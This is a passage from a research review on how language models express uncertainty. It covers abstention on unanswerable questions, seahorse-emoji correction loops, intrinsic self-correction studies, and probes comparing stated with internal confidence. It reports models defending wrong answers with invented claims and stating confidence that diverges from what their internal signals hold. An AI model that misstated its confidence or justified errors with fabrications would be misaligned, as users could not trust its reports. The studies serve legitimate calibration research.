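"None of the above" is a defensible reply to a question about an organ that does not exist, but the official score gives no credit for it. Even counting that reply as correct, GPT-6 Sol rejected the medical options on only 27% of these questions with reasoning and 43% without. Reasoning doubled the number of "I don't know" replies but also led the model to pick a medical answer more often, which resembles the pattern in AbstentionBench. The researchers ran each version only once and describe their findings as preliminary.

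The model also did not express its doubts through the probability it had to state for each option. It made 237 errors on the whole test, and in 180 of them it gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 90%. Since 148 of the errors were on unanswerable questions, at least 91 of those 148 must have had a stated probability that high.

GPT-6 Sol's 8.6% measures its default behavior, because nobody told it that some questions might be unanswerable. A candidate in a real exam would also assume that each question has an answer. GPT-6 Sol might do much better with a warning. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite earlier results for GPT-4o, which chose "I don't know" on 3.7% of such questions with a basic prompt but on 44% to 52% with prompts that warned of the possibility. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that instructions describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning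 models. The default still matters, because people who ask about something that does not exist seldom know to give a warning.

The result also can't show whether GPT-6 Sol would have admitted a gap in words before answering, because the format allowed only a letter and a set of probabilities.

### When an assumption followed by an answer is what the user wants

Most everyday questions leave something out. A person who asks how long to roast a chicken rarely gives its weight, and "about 80 minutes, assuming it weighs 1.5 kg" is more useful than "I don't know". That reply would count as a failure on a test that accepts only abstention. Liu and colleagues ruled out extra assumptions in their prompt, which makes sense for a mathematics test but would make answers to everyday questions less useful.

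Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, make a related argument. They accept "I don't know" as a response to questions that can't be answered, such as what the weather will be in 2050. When a question does have an answer, they argue that the model should identify why it is uncertain and then look for more documents, reason further or ask the user to clarify. On 650 test cases, GPT-4o identified the right cause of uncertainty 49% of the time, and the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, did so 55% of the time. A model that always named an ambiguous question as the cause would have scored 38%.

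Models tended to attribute the problem to an ambiguous question. Llama-3-70B labelled almost every ambiguous question as ambiguous, but it also gave that label to nearly everything else. When the cause was its own limited ability, it identified this only 2% of the time. In one example, the user clearly asks for a yoga class in New York, but the documents supplied are about London. The model responds by checking whether the user meant London, which shows that a model can admit to a gap but misidentify it.

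Answering with labelled assumptions is defensible because the stated gap changes the strength, range or conditions of the answer. That defence does not cover acknowledge-then-answer, where the model admits a gap but the admission changes none of these.

| Reply | What the stated gap changes |
|---|---|
| "You haven't told me her weight. Give her 50 mg." | Nothing |
| "You haven't told me her weight. At 5 mg per kilogram, a 10 kg dog would need 50 mg." | The conditions |
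| "I have no census data. It is probably between 10,000 and 15,000." | The strength and the range |
| "I have no census data. It is probably 12,847." | The strength, but not by enough |

A reader can apply the test by ignoring the admission and imagining that the model had the missing fact. If the rest of the reply would need no changes, the admission did not affect the answer. For example, "Give her 50 mg" fails because a model would write the same thing if it had been told that the dog weighed 10 kg. "A 10 kg dog would need 50 mg" passes because it leaves the owner to supply the weight.

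In the last reply in the table, "probably" weakens the claim, but not nearly enough to justify an exact figure. The answer has to change in proportion to the gap. A gap that is irrelevant to the answer need not change it, so a model that doesn't know the dog's name can still multiply her weight by five.

A condition also has to appear next to the result that depends on it. If a long reply mentions an assumed weight in its first paragraph and ends with "**Dose: 50 mg**", a dog owner who copies down only the last line will lose the assumption. When a mistake could do harm and the user can easily supply the missing fact, such as a dog's weight, asking for it is usually better than assuming it, even if the assumption is clearly labeled.

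None of these experiments scored replies in this way, so they don't show how often models admit a gap and then answer as if it were not there. Researchers could measure this by asking each question twice, once with the necessary fact and once without. The second reply would count if, apart from admitting the gap, it was as exact and firm as the first.

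## Case reports and experiments on answers that correct themselves in loops

In September 2025, people found that several chatbots, when asked whether there is a seahorse emoji, said yes, printed a picture of some other animal, took it back and tried again. Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has never included a seahorse. When a model invents an answer to an unanswerable question, the answer usually looks plausible, but here users could see that each one was wrong.

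SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025), a website that tests models on whether a seahorse emoji exists, dates the craze for asking this to a post about ChatGPT on X on 6 September. The German news site heise online put the question to GPT-5. Its article *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that the model produced a string of horses, unicorns and sea animals before suggesting a combination of two emojis instead. Claude did little better. Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly, but they also had information about a blog post on the phenomenon, so web search or recent training data may explain their success. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji*, however, lists Gemini among the models that fail.

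A SeahorseBench transcript from the open model Kimi K2 shows how a loop usually goes. The model answered that a seahorse emoji exists and printed a unicorn. It corrected itself and printed a horse as "the actual seahorse emoji". It then retracted the horse, printed the same horse again, retracted that, and printed the horse a third time as "the real one". It wrote that no official seahorse emoji exists only after the third horse.

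### Why the wrong animal comes out

The replies contain two errors, a false belief that a seahorse emoji exists and a failed attempt to print it. Theia Vogel, an independent researcher, analysed both in the blog post *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes her two suggestions for where the false belief came from. Models may have learned it from the writing of the many people who wrongly remember such an emoji, or they may have generalised from the many other sea animals in Unicode, as people do. A proposal to add a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

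To study the second error, Vogel applied the "logit lens" to an open Llama model. A language model computes each token in a series of layers, and the logit lens shows which token the model would print if it stopped at an earlier layer. Vogel found that the model had combined "seahorse" and "emoji" before it printed anything. It would combine "horse" and "emoji" in the same way before printing a real horse emoji, so it had not made an error up to this point.

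*Is there a seahorse emoji?* traces the error to the output layer. This layer compares the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, with a similar list for every token in the vocabulary. The better the match, the higher the token's score. In a simplified example with three features, the state represents "sea animal, horse, emoji", but no token has all three. Each token scores one point per feature it shares with the state, and the model converts the scores into probabilities with the standard formula, exp(score) / Σ exp(scores).

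| Token | Shared features | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse emoji | horse, emoji | 2 | 37% |
| Tropical fish emoji | sea animal, emoji | 2 | 37% |
| The word "horse" | horse | 1 | 13% |
| Car emoji | emoji | 1 | 13% |

If a seahorse emoji existed, it would score 3 and get about 50% of the probability. Without it, the probabilities still have to add up to 100%, so the near misses share that 50%. The calculation doesn't mark them as near misses. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) calls this kind of problem a vocabulary gap.

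After the model outputs a horse emoji, the horse becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next token. A horse straight after "the seahorse emoji is" looks like a mistake, and people who make such a mistake usually write something like "wait, no", so the model retracts the horse. If it continues with "the real one is", a seahorse emoji should again come next, and the output layer again picks a similar emoji instead. The loop ends when the model writes that there is no such emoji, as Kimi K2 eventually did.

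This explanation fits the transcripts well, but there is less evidence for it than its popularity suggests. The logit lens requires access to a model's internal numbers, which OpenAI does not release for GPT-5, so the explanation of GPT-5's most famous replies is inferred from a different model. *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the method, also warns that it reveals only part of the information in those numbers.

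### How far one viral case goes

A single transcript proves that a widely used model can make one false assertion after another without lowering its confidence, but it can't show how often this happens. People share the funniest replies, and the same model may loop on one attempt but not on the next. An answer without a loop can be at least as bad. In one run on SeahorseBench, the small model Qwen2.5 7B printed a dinosaur, placed it in "the fish family" and stopped.

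Emojis are also unusual because the model has to produce the emoji itself, so the error appears in the text, where the model and the reader can both detect it. A wrong population figure gives no such signal, because the vocabulary contains every digit and the model can output "12,847" exactly as it computed it. Most false answers should therefore cause no loop, and a lack of visible corrections does not show that a model is well calibrated.

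Newer models seem to answer the question correctly. Opper's *Is there a sea horse emoji?* asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all four said that no such emoji exists. Each model replied only once, and the question had been famous for months. Their developers may have fixed the underlying weakness, or the models may have learned only this one answer. Asking for other missing emojis that nobody has written about would help to show which explanation is right.

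### Committing before working

Models that answer "yes" and then look for the emoji commit to an answer before doing the work. The same order causes trouble with ordinary questions. A person asked whether 9,677 is prime would try dividing it by several numbers. A model that opens with "No" has reached its verdict using only the computation behind that first token, and the rest of its answer follows a verdict that may be wrong.

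*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, a 2023 paper, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three kinds of yes-or-no question that take several steps to answer: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator with certain attributes ever existed, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. The models usually answered first and then justified the answer, often supporting a wrong answer with a false claim such as an invented factor. When the researchers showed the models those false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Asking for step-by-step working before the answer helped, but an early mistake in the working could still lead to more.

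After committing early to a wrong answer, a model may defend it (snowballing) or keep replacing its answer (looping). Which one happens probably depends on how easy the error is to spot in the text. A horse in place of a seahorse is obvious from the surrounding words, but spotting a false factor requires doing the multiplication.

Reasoning models now do much of their working before they answer, which removes the simplest form of the problem, but they can still settle on an answer early and spend the rest of the working justifying it. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to detect this on multiple-choice questions. The method cuts off a model's working at successive points, feeds each partial version back, and records the probability the model gives each option. The working was useful if the correct option gains probability as it proceeds,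 but the later lines did little to decide the answer if one option already had nearly all the probability after the first few.

### Asking a model to check itself

If models commit to an answer too early, an obvious remedy is to ask them to review it. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no new information, such as a search result or a grade.

The 2023 DeepMind study *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* found that models asked to review their own answers often changed right ones to wrong ones. TechTalks' *LLMs can't self-correct in reasoning tasks, DeepMind study finds* (2023) quotes the researchers' explanation. If the original prompt was well designed, the first answer should already be the best the model can give. A request to review it adds no evidence about the question and may push the model away from that answer.

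Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, repeated the test on nine models from 2023 to early 2025. They asked 3,270 yes-or-no questions and followed every answer, right or wrong, with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Accuracy fell for all nine models. The table shows six of them, and its last column is calculated from the others.

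| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers overturned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.7% | 78.1% | 7.9% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11.3% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13.2% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.2% | 69.0% | 28.5% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34.0% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 58.8% | 68% |

Every model in the table changed its wrong answers more readily than its right ones, so reviewing gave some information about which answers were wrong. GPT-4o was more than twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but it still lost accuracy because it started with about five times as many right answers as wrong ones. To break even, it would have had to correct about 60% of its errors. To avoid losing accuracy, a model that is more accurate at first has to be more selective about which answers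 it changes. Llama 3.1 8B was hardly selective, and its final accuracy was about that of a coin toss.

The two reasoning models in the table, R1 and o1-preview, also did worse, although R1 lost only 1.6 points. The problem also occurred beyond yes-or-no questions. On programming tasks, o1-mini's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 79.5%, though it stayed at 66% on questions that required reading several documents. In a text-based game of household tasks, o1-mini produced about 15 "think" steps in failed attempts and about five in normal ones. Zhang and colleagues describe models in these failures as looping in thought without taking the actions that would complete the task.

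#### Does repeated checking settle down?

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the challenge for ten rounds. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions. The questions had only two possible answers, so it was mostly switching back and forth. This is a correction loop spread over a conversation, but the user starts each round.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) reach a more favourable conclusion in *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*. They report that repeated rounds of self-correction improve performance until it levels off. When they instructed models to make their answers more moral, uncertainty also fell from round to round.

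But performance can level off while individual answers keep changing. Suppose GPT-4o overturned 11.3% of its right answers and corrected 29% of its wrong ones in every round. Its accuracy would approach

0.29 / (0.113 + 0.29) ≈ 72%

and stay there, because equal numbers of answers would then be moving in each direction. About 16% of the answers would still change in every round. Real models need not keep to constant rates, but the example shows why a stable average is weak evidence of stable answers. A study of loops has to follow each answer separately.

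*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that self-correction works when the temperature is zero and the prompt is fair. A temperature of zero removes random changes by making the model always choose its most probable token. A fair prompt does not imply that the answer is wrong, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues found that "Are you sure?" affected the internal computations of Llama 3 8B in nearly the same way as "You are wrong." People seldom ask whether someone is sure unless they have doubts, and a model trained on their writing could easily have learned that implication. A user who asks the question in good faith may therefore get a new answer that is no better supported than the old one.

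### Restarts in the middle of an answer

In the seahorse loops, the model interrupted itself without being challenged, unlike in these experiments. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied such restarts by disturbing a model while it was writing. They asked for explanations of everyday and school topics, and at every token they added numbers to the model's internal state that pushed it towards an unrelated subject. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain probability but began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and more or less returned to probability.

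Llama 3.3 70B restarted in this way in 7.4% of its disturbed answers, and the new attempt was better than the first in about half of those cases. Four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of answers. The researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 trials without the disturbance.

In a further test, the researchers isolated the effect of the text by giving an undisturbed model an off-topic opening as if the model had written it. The model restarted 7 to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. So the text alone can prompt a model to correct itself, which supports the account of the seahorse loop in which the printed horse triggers the retraction. The success rates may also help explain why that loop continues. Restarts succeed less often when the cause of the error is still present, and in the seahorse case it always is, because no number of attempts will add the missing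 token.

In the same figures, the undisturbed model did not explicitly correct a plainly off-topic opening at least 86% of the time. Models also tend to leave errors in their own output that they would correct in a user's message, which is consistent with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. Models seem to be overconfident in their own text until someone questions it and underconfident afterward, which probably explains why "Are you sure?" so easily overturned right answers.

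### A possible cause in training

Reasoning models often write retractions such as "wait, no" in their reasoning traces, the text they produce while working out an answer. Such retractions are odd in the finished answer of an ordinary chat model. In 2025, Maini proposed that developers had begun to include reasoning traces in the training data of models that are supposed to answer directly, which would lead those models to think out loud in front of the user. Gwern, in *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, describes Maini's essay as using the seahorse emoji to benchmark the rise of such data in OpenAI's models from June 2023 to August 2025.

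The idea is plausible and would explain why the loops attracted attention when they did. But a model's outputs are only indirect evidence of what went into its training, and a developer can change many things between releases. Ordinary writing also contains self-corrections. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, before DeepSeek-R1 made long reasoning traces widely available, and it still wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" when McKenzie and colleagues disturbed it. Large-scale training on reasoning traces may make models correct themselves more often without being necessary for the habit.

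A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with reasoning traces and one without. McKenzie and colleagues ran a small, related experiment, training Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples of self-correction. The model then restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. The researchers caution that they tried only one training recipe. Similarly, when a prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers, but still only about half of them led to an improvement.

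### Telling a correction from a loop

A useful correction gives a reason to prefer the new answer. In "The population is 12,847. Correction: that was the 2010 count, and the 2020 table gives 13,905", the model identifies its mistake and cites the evidence for the new figure. If it writes only "Correction: it is 11,320", the reader has no reason to prefer the new figure to the old one. A model can also make a useful correction without giving a new answer, by saying that the first had no basis. Kimi K2 did this in its last sentence about the seahorse, where it withdrew the claim that had caused all the failed attempts.

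In a loop, the model states each replacement as confidently as the one before, although every retraction is evidence against the next attempt. A rule devised by the mathematician Laplace gives a rough estimate of how quickly confidence should fall. If someone has made n assertions of one kind, all of them wrong, and nothing else is known about their reliability, the chance that the next one is right is 1/(n + 2). By this rule, Kimi K2's next attempt after the unicorn and the first horse had about a 25% chance of being right, and the one after that 20%. Its wording became more confident instead, moving from "the actual seahorse emoji" to "the real one". Even these estimates were too high, because the model was again offering a horse it had already rejected.

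Scoring can hide this behavior. A grader that looks only at the final statement of the Kimi K2 reply would mark it correct, and one that looks only at the first would mark it wrong, so both would miss the confident claims in between.

A reasoning model can also loop in its reasoning and give only the last figure, much as s1.1 left its doubts about the ladder out of its answer. The user loses nothing if the model found a good reason to settle on that figure, but if it merely stopped after the third guess, the user would have learned more from seeing the loop.

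## Measurements inside the model: what it says against what it computes

When a model works through three guesses and gives only the last as its answer, a user might still see its doubt in the working. Doubt can also remain in the numbers a model computes before each word, which users never see. An overconfident answer therefore has two possible causes. The computation may not distinguish the model's sound answers from its guesses, in which case only a more capable model will help. Or the computation may distinguish them but the wording doesn't reflect the difference, and developers might then get the model to express it.

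Some earlier results suggest that models have information they don't express in their answers. The ranges derived from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities were wider than the ones it wrote, and a probe could usually distinguish flawed mathematics problems from sound ones, even in models that often made up an answer.

### Three ways to estimate internal confidence

Token probabilities are the most direct estimate of a model's internal confidence. On a multiple-choice question, the probability the model gives to the letter B is its confidence in B. This works less well for free text, because the probability of a sentence depends on its phrasing as well as its content. A model might divide its probability between "12,847 people" and "a population of 12,847", which mean the same thing.

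Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, avoids this problem by comparing meanings. Researchers ask the same question several times, have a second model group the answers that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the answers spread across the groups. In its simplest form,

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers about the town all give 12,847, in whatever words, the entropy is 0. If five give 12,847, three give 11,320 and two give 13,905, it is about 1.5. If all ten differ, it is about 3.3. Higher entropy means lower confidence.

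Probes can also estimate confidence. Researchers record a model's hidden activations on many questions, mark its answers, and find the weighted sum of the activations that best predicts which answers are right. On a new question, the probe estimates the model's chance of answering correctly.

Each of these measures can misrepresent a model's uncertainty. Token probabilities describe the next piece of text, and they can be near 100% for a wrong answer. Miao and Ungar (2026) found in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that the probabilities of three models' answers to competition mathematics problems had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 68 to 75 points, much higher than that of the confidence the models stated. Semantic entropy is zero when a model repeats the same false figure every time. A probe shows what information an observer can extract from the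 activations, but the model may never use that information in writing its answer. Probes can also fail to detect errors, and *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that its probe did so more often for errors due to a lack of ability than for near misses.

### Stated confidence barely follows token probabilities

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and internal confidence in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the newest from 2025. The models answered questions from ten tasks and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. For the eight tasks with fixed options, the researchers compared this rating with the probability the model gave the option it chose. For the two free-text tasks, they used semantic entropy instead of that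 probability.

On the fixed-option tasks, the correlation between token probabilities and ratings across individual questions averaged 0.135, which means the probabilities account for only about 2% of the variation in the ratings. Averaging each signal over a whole task, model and prompt raised the correlation to 0.48, mostly because post-trained models scored higher on both signals than base models. Among the post-trained models alone, the correlation of the averages was close to zero.

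Post-training also made the ratings less accurate. Their ECE averaged 28.7 points in post-trained models and 19.1 points in base models, which agrees with the comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. Post-training did not clearly weaken the ratings' correlation with token probabilities, which was 0.17 in post-trained models and 0.12 in base models, a difference that could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the weak correlation to bunched ratings. If a model has internal confidence of 55%, 75% and 95% in three answers but rates all of them 9 out of 10, lowering every 9 to 7.5 would correct the average, but no adjustment to the ratings could show which answer was doubtful. They therefore call stated confidence a "lossy channel". In the 14-billion-parameter base models, the standard deviation of the ratings fell from 1.23 points in Qwen2.5 to 0.71 in Qwen3. Across the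 versions they compared, the ratings' correlation with token probabilities fell from 0.34 to 0.22.

A wider spread of ratings went with a larger average gap between stated and internal confidence, so widening the spread is not a solution. The token probabilities were also bunched, often close to 100% in the larger post-trained models, which explains some of their weak correlation with the ratings. Adding insults, praise or an irrelevant remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster to the prompt raised the ratings and weakened their link with the token probabilities.

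Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found even heavier bunching in five small Qwen2.5 models, where about 87% of 15,000 confidence scores were 90 or higher. They also let the models pass on questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored nothing. Under this rule, passing only makes sense below about 67% confidence, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had given a confidence of at least 90%. Either the scores did not reflect the confidence the models acted on, or these small models could not apply the scoring rule.

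The gap between stated confidence and token probabilities varies between models. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, a study mainly about persuasion, found a substantial gap in Qwen3.5-9B but little gap in Llama 3.3 70B.

### What a probe recovers and what steering changes

Miao and Ungar looked for a better internal signal in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They had each model answer every question 50 times to measure its actual success rate, then trained a probe to predict that rate from the activations at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. In Qwen2.5, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

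The probes for accuracy and stated confidence relied on almost unrelated features of the activations. A model's activations at one point are a list of thousands of numbers, and a probe's weights pick out a direction in the space those numbers define. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For these two probes, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in so large a space would also be nearly at right angles, so the two signals have no more in common than would be expected by chance.

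The researchers tested whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes by using steering, which means adding numbers to the activations while the model generates text. They asked a model the same questions with eleven different notes encouraging high or low confidence. They then subtracted the average activations for low stated confidence from those for high stated confidence, and added or subtracted multiples of the result. On the mathematics problems, Llama's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% when steered down and 86% when steered up. Mistral's ranged from 23% to 99%. Because the questions were the same, these results show that stated confidence could move across most of the scale with no change in the evidence.

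Miao and Ungar then combined the two findings. For each question, they used the first probe's output as a target, and software chose how much to steer the model so that its stated confidence would match the target. The table gives ECE in points on the mathematics problems.

| Model | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Stated confidence after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 14.9 | 3.7 |
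| Mistral 7B | 73.5 | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.0 | 36.0 | 10.7 |

The improvement is large, but most of it probably comes from the probe. The researchers trained the probe on marked answers and then made the model repeat the probe's estimate, so a program that printed that estimate might do as well. The paper's table doesn't include that comparison. The method took 50 samples per question and a separate pass for the confidence rating. It has been shown to work only on small models and on questions with checkable answers.

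Another of the paper's claims is weaker. When a model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy became opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". But their published prompt puts the rating before the working, so the model gave its rating before doing any reasoning. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the finding by Yoon and colleagues that confidence stated after long reasoning is better calibrated.

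Probes have also outperformed stated confidence in other settings. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model that forecasts news events. The model's stated probabilities had an ECE of 9.3 points, compared with 4.4 points for a probe. Forecasts it stated at 93% came true 70% of the time. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared a probe with stated confidence in a Qwen and a Ministral reasoning model, and the probe was better on every measure. Both methods did worse on SimpleQA, the hardest set of questions, where the Qwen model's stated confidence had an ECE of 66 points. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found clear signs in the activations that a calculation used corrupted input, but stated confidence depended mostly on whether the output looked plausible.

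### How much of the signal is hidden

A successful probe can make a model seem to conceal something when a simpler explanation is enough. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others contained one edit that made it invalid. The model answered YES every time. Yet a probe would rank a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

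The model's own output scores held most of the same information. The gap between its scores for YES and NO was larger for the valid conclusion in 89% of such pairs, but YES scored higher in every case, so the model never wrote NO. Moving the cut-off to a value fitted on other problems raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's ranking accuracy was less than one percentage point higher than that of the output scores.

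Villuri and colleagues use this comparison to separate three situations that look the same from the outside:

| Situation | Does a probe find the information? | Do the output scores contain it? | What could recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced cut-off | Yes | Yes | Moving the cut-off |
| Concealed | Yes | No | Access to the activations |
| Absent | No | No | Nothing |

They found the last situation in a test where the model had to track an ant's position on a grid. On long paths, the probe ranked only 58% of pairs correctly, and the output scores ranked 54% correctly.

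A misplaced cut-off is like stated confidence that is uniformly too high, which a single correction could fix. The ratings in the 30-model study also hardly followed the order of the token probabilities, and shifting them all by the same amount would not fix that.

A probe may also detect how hard a question looks instead of anything the model has computed about the answer. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree, and compared them with a simple program trained only on word counts from the questions. In nine of eleven tests on factual questions, the probe at the earliest informative layer did no better than the word-count program. The probe at the best layer scored 4 to 13 points higher than the program in all eleven, although choosing the best of 21 layers inflates its score. The deeper layers therefore seem to contain information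 beyond the question's wording, but less than a probe's raw score suggests.

### Scoring the wording of an answer

Most answers contain no confidence number, so researchers also score how decisive the wording sounds. The faithfulness score for a sentence is

F = 1 − |D − C|

where D is its decisiveness and C is the model's internal confidence in it, both from 0 to 1. A second language model usually rates decisiveness, following examples based on how people interpret phrases such as "probably".

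Suppose 30% of a model's repeated answers give the town's population as 12,847, so C is 0.3. "The population is 12,847" has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.3. If the judge rates the decisiveness of "It is probably 12,847" at 0.7, its faithfulness is 0.6. If "It might be 12,847" is rated 0.4, its faithfulness is 0.9. A whole reply's score is the average over its sentences, so a model can raise it by adding firm statements it is sure of.

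High scores are also easier to get than the published baseline suggests. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) gives 0.5 as the baseline for wording unrelated to internal confidence. That is right for a model that always sounds certain, if its internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. With the same formula and the same spread, a model that always sounded half sure would score 0.75 without distinguishing any answer from any other.

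Rating decisiveness by how people interpret hedges may be unfair to a model that uses "perhaps" consistently, but for a different level of confidence than people expect. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) allowed for this. They told 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to use a hedge when uncertain, and collected answers to questions from 11 datasets. They estimated each model's internal confidence from the agreement among its repeated answers, then averaged it over the sentences that contained each hedge. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate group.

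The hedges had fairly stable meanings within one dataset but not across datasets. For GPT-5, the average internal confidence for a hedge differed from the internal confidence in individual sentences with that hedge by 11 points on new questions from the same dataset and by 26 points on questions from another. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 8 and 12 points, but its hedges also differed little from one another, as their averages had a standard deviation of about 8% of the mean. If the mean was 80%, most hedges would have been within 6 or 7 points of it, and a reader would have learned little from whether the model wrote "likely" or "perhaps".

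Most models ranked the hedges in a similar order across datasets, in many cases because unhedged sentences consistently differed from hedged ones. For Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the presence of a hedge is more informative than the choice of hedge. Excluding unhedged sentences lowered the correlation between rankings from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

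### Reasoning models

A model that reasons at length has more room to express doubt, but the doubt may not match its internal confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored each reasoning step from seven models on questions in mathematics, science, law and other subjects. They estimated internal confidence in three ways: from token probabilities, from token probabilities combined with hidden activations, and from agreement among repeated versions of a step.

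Reasoning training alone did not make the models more faithful. The clearest evidence comes from comparing two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with copies that other researchers had trained on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level science questions, the trained Llama's decisiveness was 0.46, down from 0.80, while its internal confidence, measured by the method that uses activations, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.53 for Llama and from 0.88 to 0.64 for Qwen. The trained copies wrote more hesitations and corrections without being less sure, so their answers understated their confidence.

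Other training had the opposite effect. DeepSeek trained a version of Qwen3-8B on the written reasoning of its larger R1 model. This version sounded more decisive than the original Qwen3-8B and had lower token-level confidence, which raised its faithfulness on Humanity's Last Exam from 0.55 to 0.79. Faithfulness therefore seems to depend on the style and confidence a model acquires in training.

The study also shows why matching a model's wording to its internal confidence would not always cure overconfidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, the reasoning model QwQ-32B got 11% of the questions right. Its wording had an average decisiveness of 0.55, and its internal confidence was between 0.61 and 0.82, depending on the method. Wording that matched those estimates would have sounded even surer. The estimates are for steps in the working, not the final answer, so they can't be compared directly with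 accuracy, but they give no sign of a well-founded doubt that the wording left out.

### When the estimates disagree

The most serious doubt about this research is whether a model has a single internal confidence to express. Gani and colleagues applied their three methods to the same text, and the methods ranked the models differently on confidence and faithfulness. The table shows averages over the five question sets.

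| Method | Internal confidence: DeepSeek-R1 8B | Internal confidence: QwQ-32B | Faithfulness: DeepSeek-R1 8B | Faithfulness: QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations and token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Token probabilities | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

DeepSeek's model was more confident than QwQ when measured by token probabilities, but less confident by the other methods. The methods also gave different results on whether wording follows internal confidence at all. Across whole pieces of reasoning, the decisiveness of the wording had a correlation of 0.63 with token probabilities but only 0.10 with agreement among samples.

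Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. After "Wait, let me", the word "check" is highly predictable, so a sentence that expresses doubt can have high token-level confidence. A model that phrases or orders its working differently on each attempt may get a low agreement score even if it always reaches the same result. The scales are also partly arbitrary. The token-probability score has no natural upper limit, so it was divided by 8 and capped at 1. A different divisor would have given the same models different faithfulness scores.

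An absolute statement such as "this model is 76% faithful" therefore means little without the measurement method. A gap between a model's wording and one estimate of its uncertainty also does not prove that the model had a definite level of uncertainty that was left out of its answer. Gani and colleagues suggest that there may be no uncertainty signal independent of the method used to measure it.

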